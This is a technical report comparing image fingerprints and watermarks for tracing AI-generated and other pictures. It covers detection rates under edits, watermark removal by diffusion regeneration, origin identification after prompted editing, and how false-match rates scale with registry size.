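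The study's main limitation as evidence about AI generators is that the registry contains no AI-generated pictures. Many product photographs have plain white backgrounds, which make some edits easier to survive and others harder. The researchers work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops provenance software but did not develop any of the methods compared. They published their scripts and results, and they got the same rates when they repeated the image test on fresh machines.

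### Detection rates

| Fingerprint | Type | True original ranked first | Detected at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | copy detector | 91.9% | 75.5% |
| SSCD | copy detector | 92.9% | 71.2% |
| DINOv2-B (base version) | general network | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| DINOv2-S (smaller version) | general network | 87.7% | 61.2% |
| PDQ, also trying flips and quarter turns | perceptual hash | 62.3% | 54.6% |
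| PDQ | perceptual hash | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| pHash, 64 bits | perceptual hash | 56.3% | 37.3% |
| CLIP (open version) | general network | 86.4% | 35.6% |
| DinoHash, 96 bits | learned hash | 76.9% | 23.7% |
| aHash | perceptual hash | 50.3% | 0.0% |

The two percentage columns differ because one counts only matches that pass a threshold set to keep false matches rare. CLIP put the right picture first for 86% of queries, but only 36% of queries also passed its threshold. This is probably because CLIP tends to match different pictures of the same subject, which only a very strict threshold can prevent. aHash found the original for half the copies but had no usable threshold, because different pictures too often had identical hashes. The 64-bit pHash, which Mohit and colleagues chose for their shared registry, detected 37.3%.

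The two best performers, SSCD and the ISC21 winner, were trained on DISC21, a dataset licensed for non-commercial research, so Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend DINOv2 for commercial services. A large company could instead train its own copy detector, as Adobe did.

Copy detectors also outperform general-purpose networks by less than earlier tests implied. Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022) reported in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* that SSCD beat SimCLR, an older general-purpose network, by 48 percentage points on DISC21. But the edited copies in DISC21 were made with the same editing software that SSCD's developers used in training. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested several methods on both DISC21 and the product photographs, using a precision measure with a maximum of 1. The ISC21 winner scored 0.917 on DISC21 and DINOv2-S scored 0.444, while on the product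 photographs they scored 0.815 and 0.703.

### Compression, crops and screenshots

Compression, resizing and changes of brightness or colour had little effect on any of the fingerprints. Cropping affected some much more than others. After a centred crop that keeps 70% of each side, and so about half the area, SSCD still ranked the true original first for 98% of copies, DINOv2-S for 91%, and PDQ for none.

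PDQ fails on the crop because it rescales every image to the same 64 by 64 grid. A detail that was 15% of the way in from the left edge is on the edge after the crop, a shift of nearly ten grid cells. The finest patterns PDQ measures have bands about four cells wide, so this shift swaps light and dark over much of the image and changes the hash bits almost at random. A rotation of 15 degrees has a similar effect and also reduced PDQ's detections to zero. Mirror images and quarter turns are easier to handle because the search can compute PDQ for all eight orientations of the query, which raised PDQ's detection rate from 49.5% to 54.6%.

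PDQ's 49.5% is an average of two extremes, since PDQ recognises almost every copy after about half of the edits and almost none after the rest. The chance of recognising a given copy therefore depends on how it was edited. If a social network has only shrunk and recompressed a picture, PDQ is nearly as good as the best copy detector, but it is useless once somebody has trimmed the picture substantially. All the averages in this study need the same caution, because they count each of the 35 edits equally and nobody knows how often each one happens to real images online.

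*MONET* (2026), which presents a dataset for training text-to-image models, used pHash to remove duplicate images and then SSCD to catch the flips, large crops and replaced backgrounds that pHash misses. SSCD removed another 5.22 million images, though it also matched some different pictures made from the same template. *MONET* lists colour and tone shifts among the edits that defeat pHash, but the results for the product photographs do not support this, at least for moderate shifts.

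Nearly every method failed on screenshots, which in this benchmark show the picture inside a larger image that includes the surrounding interface. The ISC21 winner ranked the original first for 18% of these copies, the best method with a commercial licence did so for 4%, and the perceptual hashes did so for none. When the researchers pasted the picture at half size onto another photograph, the figures were 58%, 21% and zero. A single fingerprint describes the whole image, and most of the image in these copies is not the original picture. Even SSCD did poorly, although Pizzi and colleagues had trained it on pictures combined with other pictures.

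A screenshot trimmed down to the picture is much easier to match, because it is close to a resized original with a slight crop. A checking tool could ask users to do this trimming before it searches. When the picture remains part of a larger image, the standard method is to match many small details separately, which requires storing more than one fingerprint per image.

Copies with only part of the picture changed fall between these extremes. Kazempourradi and colleagues made 6,000 such copies from 500 registered photographs, altering between 1% and 25% of the area by pasting in part of another photograph, filling in a region, recolouring it or adding a label with new text. SSCD ranked the original first for 98% of them, DINOv2-S for 93% and PDQ for 75%. Passing the match threshold was again harder than ranking first. With thresholds loose enough that about 1% of unregistered queries matched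 something, SSCD detected 99% of the copies with 1% of their area changed, but only 33% of those with a quarter changed. Large edits can therefore prevent a match even without the training that Adobe uses to separate edited pictures from their originals.

If the registry keeps the original picture as well as its hash, software can align the original with the edited copy and show where they differ. Comparing the pixels directly located the altered areas fairly well. PDQ hashes of small tiles couldn't locate them because recompression alone changed the hashes, so a registry that stores only hashes can't show where a picture was edited.

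### DinoHash on a million generated images

Singhi and colleagues tested DinoHash on a million AI-generated images from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion outputs and their prompts. To imitate a screenshot, they cut 20% off each side, which leaves 36% of the area, and saved the result at a JPEG quality of 30, which is strong compression. They then changed the brightness or contrast by up to 30%, blurred the image slightly, or applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood.

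The researchers first measured bit accuracy for two hashes, DinoHash and NeuralHash, and two watermarks, Stable Signature and DCT-DWT, the second of which hides its message in wave patterns without using a neural network. Bit accuracy is the average share of a hash's bits that stay the same after the edits or, for a watermark, the share of message bits that the detector reads correctly. DinoHash improved average bit accuracy by 12% over the other methods. Most of its advantage came after blurring and filtering, since all the methods performed about equally well after changes of brightness and contrast.

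The second measure is the detection rate at a given false-match rate. For this measure, the researchers made the edits harder by blanking out a square with sides a fifth as long as the image's and writing ten random characters over the picture. DinoHash again did much better than NeuralHash and Stable Signature. The researchers left out DCT-DWT because its results were close to random.

The DinoHash comparison included DCT-DWT, a weak watermark, but not TrustMark, a much better one. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that DCT-DWT's detector reads the message at little better than chance even after mild compression, at a JPEG quality of 75. *DINOHash*, a workshop paper from a 2025 machine-learning conference, describes watermarks in its abstract as "easily broken by compression, cropping, or model leaks". The claim about compression is out of date, since TrustMark's identifier came back intact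 from all 85 test photographs at a JPEG quality of 75 in the October 2026 benchmark. The claim about cropping is fair for TrustMark, but not for every modern watermark.

### Why the two tests disagree about DinoHash

Differences in the edits tested explain part of the disagreement. Singhi and colleagues used edits that kept the picture upright and filling the frame. The later benchmark's 35 edits include rotations and pictures pasted into other pictures, which DINOv2, the network underneath DinoHash, often fails to match too. But DinoHash still ranked the true original first for 76.9% of the benchmark's queries. The threshold rejected most of the correct matches even though they were at the top of the list.

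The two studies chose their thresholds differently. Singhi and colleagues relied on the coin-toss formula, under which two unrelated hashes differ in 22 bits or fewer about once in 20 million pairs. If the formula holds, a registry could accept up to 22 differing bits and stay within the benchmark's limit of one false match in ten million pairs.

Kazempourradi and colleagues set the threshold by counting actual false matches, and their result suggests that it had to be much stricter than 22 bits. Roughly four in ten of their queries were compressed, resized or changed in brightness or colour. These edits should flip only a few of DinoHash's bits, so a threshold of 22 should have accepted nearly all of these copies. But DinoHash detected only 23.7% of all queries, so it must have missed many of them. The threshold probably had to be stricter because different product photographs get more similar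 hashes than the formula predicts.

Bit accuracy doesn't reveal this problem because it compares an edited copy only with its original. Suppose the copy differs from the original in 15 of 96 bits. Its bit accuracy is 84%, and it would easily pass under the coin-toss formula. But if many different pictures in the registry also differ from each other by 15 bits or fewer, the registry must reject the copy to avoid false matches.

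The choice of images may also help explain each result. Singhi and colleagues tested DinoHash on images from DiffusionDB, the collection they had fine-tuned it on. Product photographs on white backgrounds vary less than generated images, which probably made the benchmark harder for a hash with so few bits. Neither study set DinoHash's threshold using unregistered generated images, as a generator's registry would need to.

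Longer hashes may do better. Kazempourradi and colleagues also reduced DINOv2-S features to 256 bits by taking their signs along random directions. This hash detected 51.9% of copies, compared with 61.2% for the full features. DinoHash's model page, proteus-photos' *DINOHash*, now recommends a 512-bit version and offers a 96-bit one as an alternative. The 23.7% figure applies only to a 96-bit version, and the longer hash could improve on it considerably.

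### TrustMark and fingerprints on the same copies

To compare the two families, Kazempourradi and colleagues put a TrustMark watermark in each of the registered product photographs and applied the same edits to the marked images. They set TrustMark to use 61 of its 100 bits for the identifier, 35 for error correction and 4 for a version number. According to *TrustMark* (2023), the paper that introduced the watermark, error correction can repair the small number of bits that the detector misreads, but it shortens the message. They counted a copy as traced by its watermark only if the detector recovered all 61 identifier bits correctly. For fingerprints, they again set the threshold at one false match in ten million pairs.

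TrustMark traced 62% of the copies and DINOv2-S traced 61%. At least one of them succeeded on 69%, and both succeeded on 55%. The table gives the corresponding figures for other fingerprints.

| Fingerprint used with TrustMark | Traced by fingerprint | Traced by both | Traced by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 61% | 55% | 69% |
| ISC21 winner | 76% | 60% | 78% |
| SSCD | 68% | 58% | 72% |
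| PDQ | 49% | 47% | 64% |

The TrustMark watermark and the DINOv2-S fingerprint each survived some edits that the other did not. TrustMark did better on copies with added noise, text or emoji, a changed perspective, or simulated rephotographing. DINOv2-S did better on copies that had been made into captioned memes, given a border, skewed or rotated by five degrees. These edits move TrustMark's hidden pattern away from the positions its detector checks. The fingerprint describes the picture as a whole, so small movements have little effect on it. Both methods failed on large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, screenshots and pictures pasted onto other photographs.

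Adding TrustMark to DINOv2 increases the share of images traced by eight percentage points. Adding it to the ISC21 winner gains only two points, because that fingerprint already traces nearly everything TrustMark does. That small gain is the study's best evidence for replacing watermarks with fingerprints, but companies would have to retrain the ISC21 copy detector on their own data. PDQ is a much weaker substitute, since TrustMark alone traces 62% of images and adding PDQ gains only two points.

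TrustMark and DINOv2-S nearly tie partly because of which edits were tested. More noise and captions would put TrustMark ahead, while more borders and slight rotations would favour the DINOv2-S fingerprint. The fingerprint limits false matches through a threshold set by measurement. TrustMark's detector sometimes reports a message in an unmarked picture, so a service has to check every identifier against its registry.

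### Watermarks that survive cropping

TrustMark's weakness is cropping, which other watermarks survive much better. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested several watermarks on 85 ordinary photographs, using 14 routine edits such as compression, shrinking, blur and cropping. After a crop that kept half the width and half the height, or a quarter of the area, TrustMark's detector read 51% of the bits correctly, no better than guessing. The detector for PixelSeal, a newer watermark, read 83% correctly. The Watermark Anything Model (WAM), whose detector first locates the marked parts of an image, reached 96%.

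WAM's message is 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion identifiers. The service that makes ten million images a day would use them up in about 14 months. At its normal strength, WAM recovered every bit correctly from 83% of the copies, averaged over the 14 edits, and TrustMark from 85%. Doubling the strength of WAM's mark raised its figure to 96% but lowered the image quality to 39.4 decibels, just under the 40 that Collomosse and Parsons give as the minimum for artists and designers.

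PixelSeal carries 256 bits but has no error correction, so a service cannot read the identifier directly after a heavy crop, which leaves 17% of the bits wrong. The service can still check whether a picture carries one particular identifier, because the probability that 167 or more of the 256 bits match by chance is less than one in a million. A fingerprint search could therefore supply a candidate and PixelSeal could confirm it, which is the reverse of Adobe's procedure.

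Kazempourradi and colleagues did not run WAM or PixelSeal through the 35 edits used for fingerprints, so the near tie they found is only between DINOv2-S and TrustMark. A watermark that combined WAM's tolerance of crops with a longer identifier would probably have beaten DINOv2-S. It might also be readable from a picture inside a screenshot, where every fingerprint in the study did badly, but the 14 edits used to test watermarks did not include screenshots.

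### Fingerprinting after watermarking

A service that uses both methods has to embed the watermark first and compute the fingerprint afterwards, because the watermark changes the picture slightly and can alter some fingerprints enough to prevent a match. Kazempourradi and colleagues compared the fingerprint of each watermarked product photograph with that of the unmarked original. The two failed to match for 0.3% of the images with PDQ, 5.7% with DINOv2-S and 17.7% with SSCD.

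ISCC, a 64-bit hash defined by an international standard, was the worst affected. It is the only open standard among the fingerprints on C2PA's list. The watermark moved 62% of its codes past the match threshold. ISCC trims plain borders from a picture before computing the hash, so it can recognise a copy with an added white margin. On a product photograph with a white background, the watermark's faint pattern changes how much ISCC trims, which shifts the rest of the picture on its grid.

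A service that registers fingerprints of the unmarked originals instead of the watermarked images it publishes can miss many more edited copies. The search detected 47% of the edited copies when the registry held ISCC codes of the marked images, but only 19% when it held codes of the unmarked originals. The drop would probably be smaller for generated pictures, which usually have detail right up to the edge, but computing the fingerprint from the published image takes no extra work and avoids the problem for every method. If a service adds watermarks to its old images before releasing them again, it should register the new fingerprints and keep the earlier ones, because unmarked copies will still be in circulation.

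Kazempourradi and colleagues fingerprinted the same 200 files on a cloud server and an Apple laptop to test whether the computer affects the result. PDQ, pHash and ISCC gave identical bits on both machines. The Marr–Hildreth hash, an older method, gave different bits for 89% of the files, and for 23 of the 200 the two fingerprints were too far apart to match.

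## Whether hashes survive the regeneration used to remove watermarks

People can deliberately remove a watermark by regeneration, in which a generative model rebuilds the picture. Researchers have measured the effect on watermarks since 2023, but there appears to be no published measurement of how well PDQ, SSCD, DINOv2 or DinoHash matches a regenerated picture to the original when the two still look the same. Kazempourradi and colleagues write that a fingerprint survives the removal of a watermark, but neither their benchmark nor the main DinoHash comparison by Singhi and colleagues includes regenerated copies. The claim that hashes survive regeneration therefore depends on reasoning and on tests of related problems.

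### How rebuilding a picture erases a watermark

Most invisible watermarks are faint patterns spread over a picture. Regeneration can remove them by first adding noise, which obscures the pattern along with the finest real detail. A diffusion model, the type of generator behind Stable Diffusion, then cleans the picture. It has learned to turn noisy pictures into clean ones, so it can fill in natural-looking detail, but it doesn't restore the watermark because clean pictures don't normally contain it. An autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a short code and expands it again, can have the same effect without added noise, since the code may leave out a faint pattern.

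The result of regeneration depends on how much noise is added. With no noise, the output is the watermarked picture, and with the maximum, it has nothing to do with the input. Removing the watermark while keeping the picture requires a level in between.

### What the removability proof covers

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, considered an attacker who has only the marked image, does not know how the watermark works and cannot query its detector. Their theorem covers every watermark, existing or future, that changes an image by at most some distance Δ, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

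Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each number in the encoded picture, and let L be the factor by which encoding stretches or shrinks the difference that the watermark makes. Any detector that wrongly flags a share ε₁ of unmarked images must then miss at least this share of the marked ones:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε₁) − LΔ/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the bound with L = 1 and noise of 1.16 times Δ. At that level, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked images must miss at least 93% of the marked ones. That is little better than flagging 1% of all images at random, which would miss 99%.

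The theorem guarantees that regeneration removes the watermark, but not that it preserves the picture. Adding the noise directly to the pixels, for example, would obliterate the picture. A watermark at 40 decibels changes a typical pixel value by 1% of the range from black to white. Over the 786,432 values in a 512 by 512 colour picture, those changes amount to a distance of about nine times the full range, and the theorem requires noise of that size on every value. Encoding the picture before adding noise helps if the encoder shrinks the watermark, and Zhao and colleagues found that neural encoders do this for existing watermarks.

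A second theorem gives a conditional guarantee about image quality. If a model can rebuild a noisy unmarked picture to within a certain error, it can also rebuild the marked version to within that error, with a somewhat higher chance of failure. How good the rebuilt picture looks therefore has to be tested by experiment. Zhao and colleagues also note that their removal theorem does not strictly apply to autoencoders, because an autoencoder's noise depends on the picture.

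The theorem is about telling apart two versions of a picture that are a small distance apart, such as a marked picture and its original. A fingerprint search usually has to tell apart very different pictures, so the theorem doesn't prove that fingerprints fail. But the same bound applies to any two images that close together. If a registry holds two such images under different accounts, no method can reliably tell which one a sufficiently noisy regenerated copy came from.

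### Removal tests since 2023

Zhao and colleagues tested four watermarks on 500 photographs and 500 images from Stable Diffusion. Regeneration removed three of them, DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN and SSL, from over 99% of the images. For RivaGAN, they report 98% removal with the peak signal-to-noise ratio still above 30 decibels, a level that corresponds to a typical error of about 8 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. An overly strict detection test does not explain these failures, since the threshold was lenient enough that about 1% of unmarked images would have passed.

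The fourth watermark, StegaStamp, survived until the noise was much stronger. It also changes the picture far more than the others, leaving it at about 28 decibels, compared with 38 to 42 for the other three. This fits the theorem, in which a larger Δ needs more noise. A company can therefore make removal harder, but only by giving all its users worse pictures.

*WAVES* (2024) turned such tests into a standard benchmark that combines ordinary distortions, regeneration and adversarial attacks (small changes computed to mislead a detector). It uses two collections of generated images and MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, reports that the benchmark exposed previously unrecognised weaknesses in all three of the main watermarks it tested: Stable Signature, StegaStamp and Tree-Ring.

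NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, held a watermark-removal competition in 2024. Entrants had partial knowledge of the watermarks in one track and none in the other. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes the entry that won both tracks and reports that it removed fundamentally different kinds of watermark while preserving the images' appearance. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, confirm that the winning system relied on regeneration.

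Regeneration can also remove newer watermarks. In *InvisMark*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2024) presented a Microsoft watermark that is much harder to see than earlier ones, at about 51 decibels. They regenerated ten marked images at increasing noise levels. The watermark survived light regeneration, but by the time image quality had fallen to about 25 decibels, its detector did no better than chance. Xu and colleagues count this as a significant loss of quality, which is true by their measure, a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the original. But a diffusion model replaces detail with other plausible detail, so a regenerated picture can score badly and still look fine to someone who has never seen the original. Ten images are also too few to give a reliable removal rate.

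In recent related work, Kazempourradi and colleagues describe W-Bench, a benchmark that tests eleven watermarks against regeneration, prompted editing and conversion to video. It comes with VINE, a watermark built on a diffusion model. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) studies five public removal attacks and argues that an attack can remove a watermark without hiding the removal from forensic software. Traces of tampering could show that someone has processed a picture, but they would not lead a checking tool to the original record.

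### Why a fingerprint might still match

A person who strips the watermark from a picture still wants to use the picture, so the regenerated version should look much like the original and have a similar fingerprint. This argument assumes that the attacker needs the same picture, that similar-looking pictures have similar fingerprints, and that the two fingerprints are close enough to match under a strict threshold.

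An attacker does not always need to keep the picture the same. The designer's fake flood image works as news if viewers recognise the monument and believe the flood is real. They have never seen the original, so they won't notice that the waves or clouds have changed. The argument is stronger for pictures whose value depends on their exact appearance, such as an artist's work or an already famous image.

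An image's PDQ hash probably changes little after light regeneration, because the image still looks similar. At 25 decibels, where InvisMark failed, the typical pixel error is about 14 on the 0 to 255 scale. For an image 512 pixels wide, each brightness value that PDQ uses is the mean of 64 pixels. If the errors are independent between pixels, averaging divides them by eight, to less than 2. This estimate is too optimistic if the model brightens a whole region or moves the outline of a building, because averaging does not cancel these changes.

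A rough formula shows how much change a threshold allows. Suppose regeneration adds a random error to each number behind a hash, with a typical size of r times the number itself. The expected share of flipped bits is then arctan(r)/π. PDQ's usual limit of 30 bits out of 256 corresponds to r = 0.39, so a match would stay likely until errors reached almost two fifths of the size of a typical coefficient. For DinoHash, a limit of 22 bits out of 96 would allow r = 0.88, while a stricter limit of 10 bits would allow only 0.34.

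Stronger rebuilding changes the picture more, and the mathematics of diffusion models shows how. Wang, Sun and colleagues, in *Origin Identification for Text-Guided Image-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a paper from a 2025 conference, use this relation:

encoded result − encoded original = σ × (noise added − noise estimated by the model)

The factor σ, the strength of the noise relative to the picture, ranged from 0.10 to 0.57 in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. The same error in the model's noise estimate would therefore change the picture nearly six times as much at the top of the range as at the bottom. The estimate also depends on the text prompt. A prompt that fits the picture helps the model estimate the noise correctly, while one that describes something else shifts the result towards different content, so faithful regeneration and prompted editing differ in degree.

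This is also a reason to use watermarks and fingerprints together. A little noise removes a fragile watermark, and the fingerprint is most likely to survive at that level. To remove a robust watermark such as StegaStamp, an attacker has to use more noise, which is more likely to damage both the picture and the fingerprint.

### Finding the original after prompted editing

The closest thing to a direct test is the same origin-identification study, which looked for the originals of pictures that generators had rebuilt under a new prompt. Wang, Sun and colleagues took 5,000 images from DISC21, a collection of ordinary online pictures, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a prompt for each that suggested a plausible change. Seven diffusion models then each produced a new version of every image. The task was to find each original among a million images.

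Existing fingerprints almost always failed to match regenerated copies to their originals. The table shows how often each fingerprint ranked the true original first, alongside its result for ordinary edits in the October 2026 benchmark.

| Fingerprint | After ordinary edits | After prompted regeneration |
|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 92.9% | 12.5% |
| ISC21 winner | 91.9% | 5.0% |
| DINOv2 | 87.2% | 2.9% |
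| CLIP | 86.4% | 1.8% |

Differences between the studies are unlikely to explain so large a drop, although the two columns come from different pictures, the second collection was about ten times larger, and the studies may have used different versions of DINOv2 and CLIP. SSCD and the ISC21 winner learned to ignore hand-coded changes (crops, filters and overlays), but a generator changes pictures in ways that this training never covered.

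Training a network on regenerated pictures makes it much better at matching them to their originals. Wang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2 to make two million such pictures from 100,000 originals. A conventional network trained on these pairs ranked the right original first for 83.2% of test copies made by Stable Diffusion 2, but for only 46.5% on average when other models made the copies. The lower figure is more relevant because a registry's operators cannot know which generator an attacker will use.

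Their own method worked much better across different models. The encoder of Stable Diffusion 2 first turns a 256 by 256 picture into 4,096 numbers. A linear transformation then computes weighted sums of these numbers that stay nearly constant when a model rebuilds the picture. The method ranked the original first for 86.6% of copies from Stable Diffusion 2 and 84.5% of copies from the six other models. Wang and colleagues present a proof that such a transformation exists, but it assumes that the model estimates the noise almost perfectly, so the experiments are better evidence than the theory. They also note that the proof doesn't cover editing tools such as InstructPix2Pix, which work differently.

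Even without the added transformation, matching images by the encoder's numbers found the original for 43% to 47% of the copies. Because the encoder keeps the picture's spatial arrangement, a little like a thumbnail, this suggests that much of the layout survived in many copies that SSCD and DINOv2 failed to recognise. A layout hash such as PDQ might therefore do better on regenerated pictures than on crops, where it fails because cropping shifts the whole layout. This is a guess, since Wang and colleagues did not include PDQ.

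The 84.5% also measures only how often the original ranked first, and every query had an original in the collection. It is not a detection rate, because a real registry receives many pictures it has never stored and must reject them. A threshold strict enough to do that could remove many correct matches, as it did for CLIP on ordinary copies. Until somebody measures this, origin identification is better suited to producing a shortlist for a person to check than to automatic labelling.

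These results rule out the general claim that a content fingerprint survives any change a generative model makes to a picture. They do not show that fingerprints fail when someone only strips a watermark, because the prompts asked for visible changes, and a person removing a watermark usually wants to change the picture as little as possible.

### Pictures that look alike without being copies

An earlier study, *Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), measured how closely fingerprints match human judgments of copying by generators. It paired 40,000 existing images with pictures that Stable Diffusion had made from similar descriptions. Ten trained annotators rated each pair from 0 (no replication) to 5 (total replication). Stable Diffusion never received the existing images as input, so its pictures are not regenerated copies.

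The fingerprints agreed poorly with people's ratings. The correlation was 29.1% for SSCD and 39.0% for DINOv2, where 100% would mean perfect agreement. A network that Wang and colleagues trained on the ratings reached 56.3%. For each generator, they also collected 100 pairs that people had judged to be total replication. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average SSCD similarity of these pairs was 0.12 for Stable Diffusion and 0.18 for Midjourney, while the DINOv2 averages were 0.77 and 0.53.

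Wang and colleagues treat low similarity scores as errors, which makes sense for a copyright holder looking for imitations. For tracing, SSCD's low scores may be correct, because two pictures made separately should lead to separate records, and DINOv2's higher scores could cause false matches. The study therefore provides little evidence about how many regenerated copies a registry would miss. It does undermine the assumption that similar-looking pictures always produce similar fingerprints, since people can judge one picture to be a total replica of another while a leading copy detector finds almost no similarity between them.

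### When a rebuilt picture is still the same image

*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), a study of how often diffusion models copy their training images, says it is subjective how similar two images must be to count as replication. The threshold may depend on the observer and on how much pictures of that kind vary. Two close-ups of a daisy can look nearly identical by coincidence, while two equally similar paintings of a battle almost certainly share a source.

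Tracing only has to establish whether one picture descends from another. If someone regenerates a registered daytime street scene as a night scene, the new picture descends from the old one even though it looks quite different. A match would correctly show where the layout came from, but not who made the change, and the account in the record may belong to someone who had nothing to do with it. This applies to faithful regeneration too, since the person who made the original may not be the one who removed its watermark. A registry could reduce the risk of misattribution by describing the match as a probable source rather than the same image.

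A registry that also holds photographs increases the risk that a match makes an altered picture look genuine. Singhi and colleagues envisage camera makers such as Canon registering pictures alongside companies such as OpenAI. If someone runs a registered news photograph through a diffusion model and the fingerprint still matches, the tool returns the camera's record for a picture in which AI has redrawn every pixel. A single threshold cannot suit both uses, because tolerating regeneration helps to find generated images but makes a match less reliable for confirming photographs.

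### Watermarks in a picture's overall structure

Some watermarks are also designed to survive regeneration by relying on parts of a picture that an attacker has to keep. Diffusion models start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. Tree-Ring, a watermark for these models, places a pattern in that starting noise, so the pattern influences the composition. Detection software runs the generation process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the pattern. Nemecek and colleagues put Tree-Ring and a similar method, Gaussian Shading, in a separate class from watermarks such as TrustMark, which a service adds to a finished picture.

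The removability theorem is of little use against Tree-Ring because the marked picture differs considerably from the unmarked one. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, both pictures show an astronaut riding a horse in Zion National Park, but they are visibly different. The distance Δ between them is therefore large, and guaranteeing removal would take a lot of noise. Users don't see the difference as damage because they receive only the marked picture.

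The Tree-Ring watermark survived regeneration by two autoencoders and a diffusion model in tests on images generated from photograph captions and user-written prompts. After each attack, the detector still found the watermark in at least 99.4% of the images, at a false-positive rate of 1%. No one has published evidence this strong that a perceptual hash survives regeneration, and the result weakens the argument that only hashes can withstand it.

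Zhao and colleagues report that Tree-Ring survived at only one diffusion noise level, well below the highest they used on other watermarks, and *WAVES* later found weaknesses in it. A false-positive rate of 1% would flag 10,000 of every million unmarked pictures, far too many for automatic labelling. The test also checked only whether the watermark was present. Tracing an image to one record would require many distinguishable patterns, which would give the detector more chances to pick the wrong one.

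A service also cannot add Tree-Ring to a finished picture. Detecting Tree-Ring requires running the generator backwards, which takes much more computing than reading a TrustMark, so a browser could not easily do it for every picture on a page. A service that generates its own images could still use Tree-Ring to establish that a rebuilt picture came from its model, and a fingerprint to suggest which record it came from.

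## How false matches grow with the size of the registry

A fingerprint search compares the submitted image with millions or billions of records. Two different images may be very unlikely to match, but each additional record is another chance for a false match.

### Adding up the chances

Suppose someone looks up a picture that is not in the registry, so any match is false. If pᵢ is the probability that the picture matches entry i, the expected number of false matches among N entries is p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N. This sum equals Np, where p is the average of these probabilities, or the pair-level false-match rate. The formula holds even if the matches are not independent.

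The query-level false-match rate is the probability that an unregistered picture matches anything at all in the registry. It cannot be higher than the expected number of matches, because every lookup that goes wrong adds at least one match to that number. It also cannot be higher than 1. So

P(at least one false match) ≤ min(1, Np)

Kazempourradi and colleagues set their main thresholds at a pair-level false-match rate of one in ten million. The table shows what that rate means for larger registries and how low p must be to guarantee a query-level rate of at most 1%.

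| Registered images | Expected false matches per lookup at p = 10⁻⁷ | p needed for a query-level rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 million | 1 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 billion | 100 | 10⁻¹¹ |

With ten million images in the registry, an unregistered picture gets one false match on average. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or about 63%. But false matches tend to cluster. If a registry holds a hundred versions of one design, a picture that matches one of them may match them all. The same average could then come from one lookup in a hundred returning a hundred false matches. Np can therefore greatly overstate the share of lookups affected, but a service that doesn't know how its false matches cluster can only rely on Np as an upper bound.

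Generated images would fill a registry quickly. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021), a study of how people evade perceptual hashes, mentions a database of 250,000 entries at an industry forum against terrorism and one of 47.2 million at the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The service that makes ten million images a day would pass the larger database in five days and reach a billion images in a hundred days. After a year, it would need a pair-level false-match rate below three in a trillion.

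A threshold that was strict enough at launch therefore becomes too loose as the registry grows, and tightening it causes the system to miss more genuine copies. When Kazempourradi and colleagues lowered the target false-match rate per pair from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸, detection fell from 61.2% to 57.1% for DINOv2-S and from 71.2% to 69.7% for SSCD. These losses are modest, but a registry of a billion images would need a target another thousand times stricter.

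### What coin tosses would predict

Under the coin-toss formula that Singhi and colleagues use for DinoHash, the number of matching bits follows a binomial distribution. The table shows the results for 96 bits at different distance limits.

| Largest distance accepted | Chance per pair | Expected false matches, 10 million images | Expected false matches, 1 billion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
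| 19 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| 22 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.5 | 47 |

In this range, allowing one more differing bit makes a false match roughly three to five times as likely. Even under the formula, a limit of 16 bits would be barely strict enough for a billion images, and a limit of 22 would be far too loose.

PDQ's documentation, as quoted on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software written in Go, recommends counting two hashes as a match if they differ in 31 bits or fewer. In practice this is the same as the usual limit of 30, because PDQ distances are nearly always even. If PDQ's 256 bits were fair and independent, the same calculation would give a chance of about 8 × 10⁻³⁸ that two unrelated images match. At that rate, a registry of a billion images that had answered a billion lookups every second since the Big Bang would probably not have produced a single false match.

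### Why real images are not coin tosses

PDQ's bits cannot be fully independent, because the median rule makes half of them ones, but that alone hardly changes the chance of a false match. If two hashes each have exactly 128 ones and are otherwise random, the chance that they differ in 31 or fewer bits is still about 3 × 10⁻³⁸.

A more serious problem is that unrelated pictures often resemble one another. Many have a bright sky above darker ground or a subject in the middle of a plain background, so their hashes agree on several bits. Correlated bits make the distances between unrelated images spread more widely around the average, so more pairs are close together.

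Iris scanners have the same difficulty, since neighbouring parts of an eye look alike. *Iris Recognition* (2020) handles this by finding the binomial distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation as the distances between the codes of different eyes. If m is the mean share of differing bits and s is its standard deviation, the equivalent number of independent coin tosses is m(1 − m)/s². The table applies this formula to the distances McKeown and Buchanan measured between random pairs of Flickr photographs.

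| Hash | Bits stored | Equivalent independent bits |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 256 | 243 |
| NeuralHash | 96 | 69 |
| pHash | 64 | 59 |
| Blockhash | 256 | 41 |
| Wavehash | 64 | 16 |

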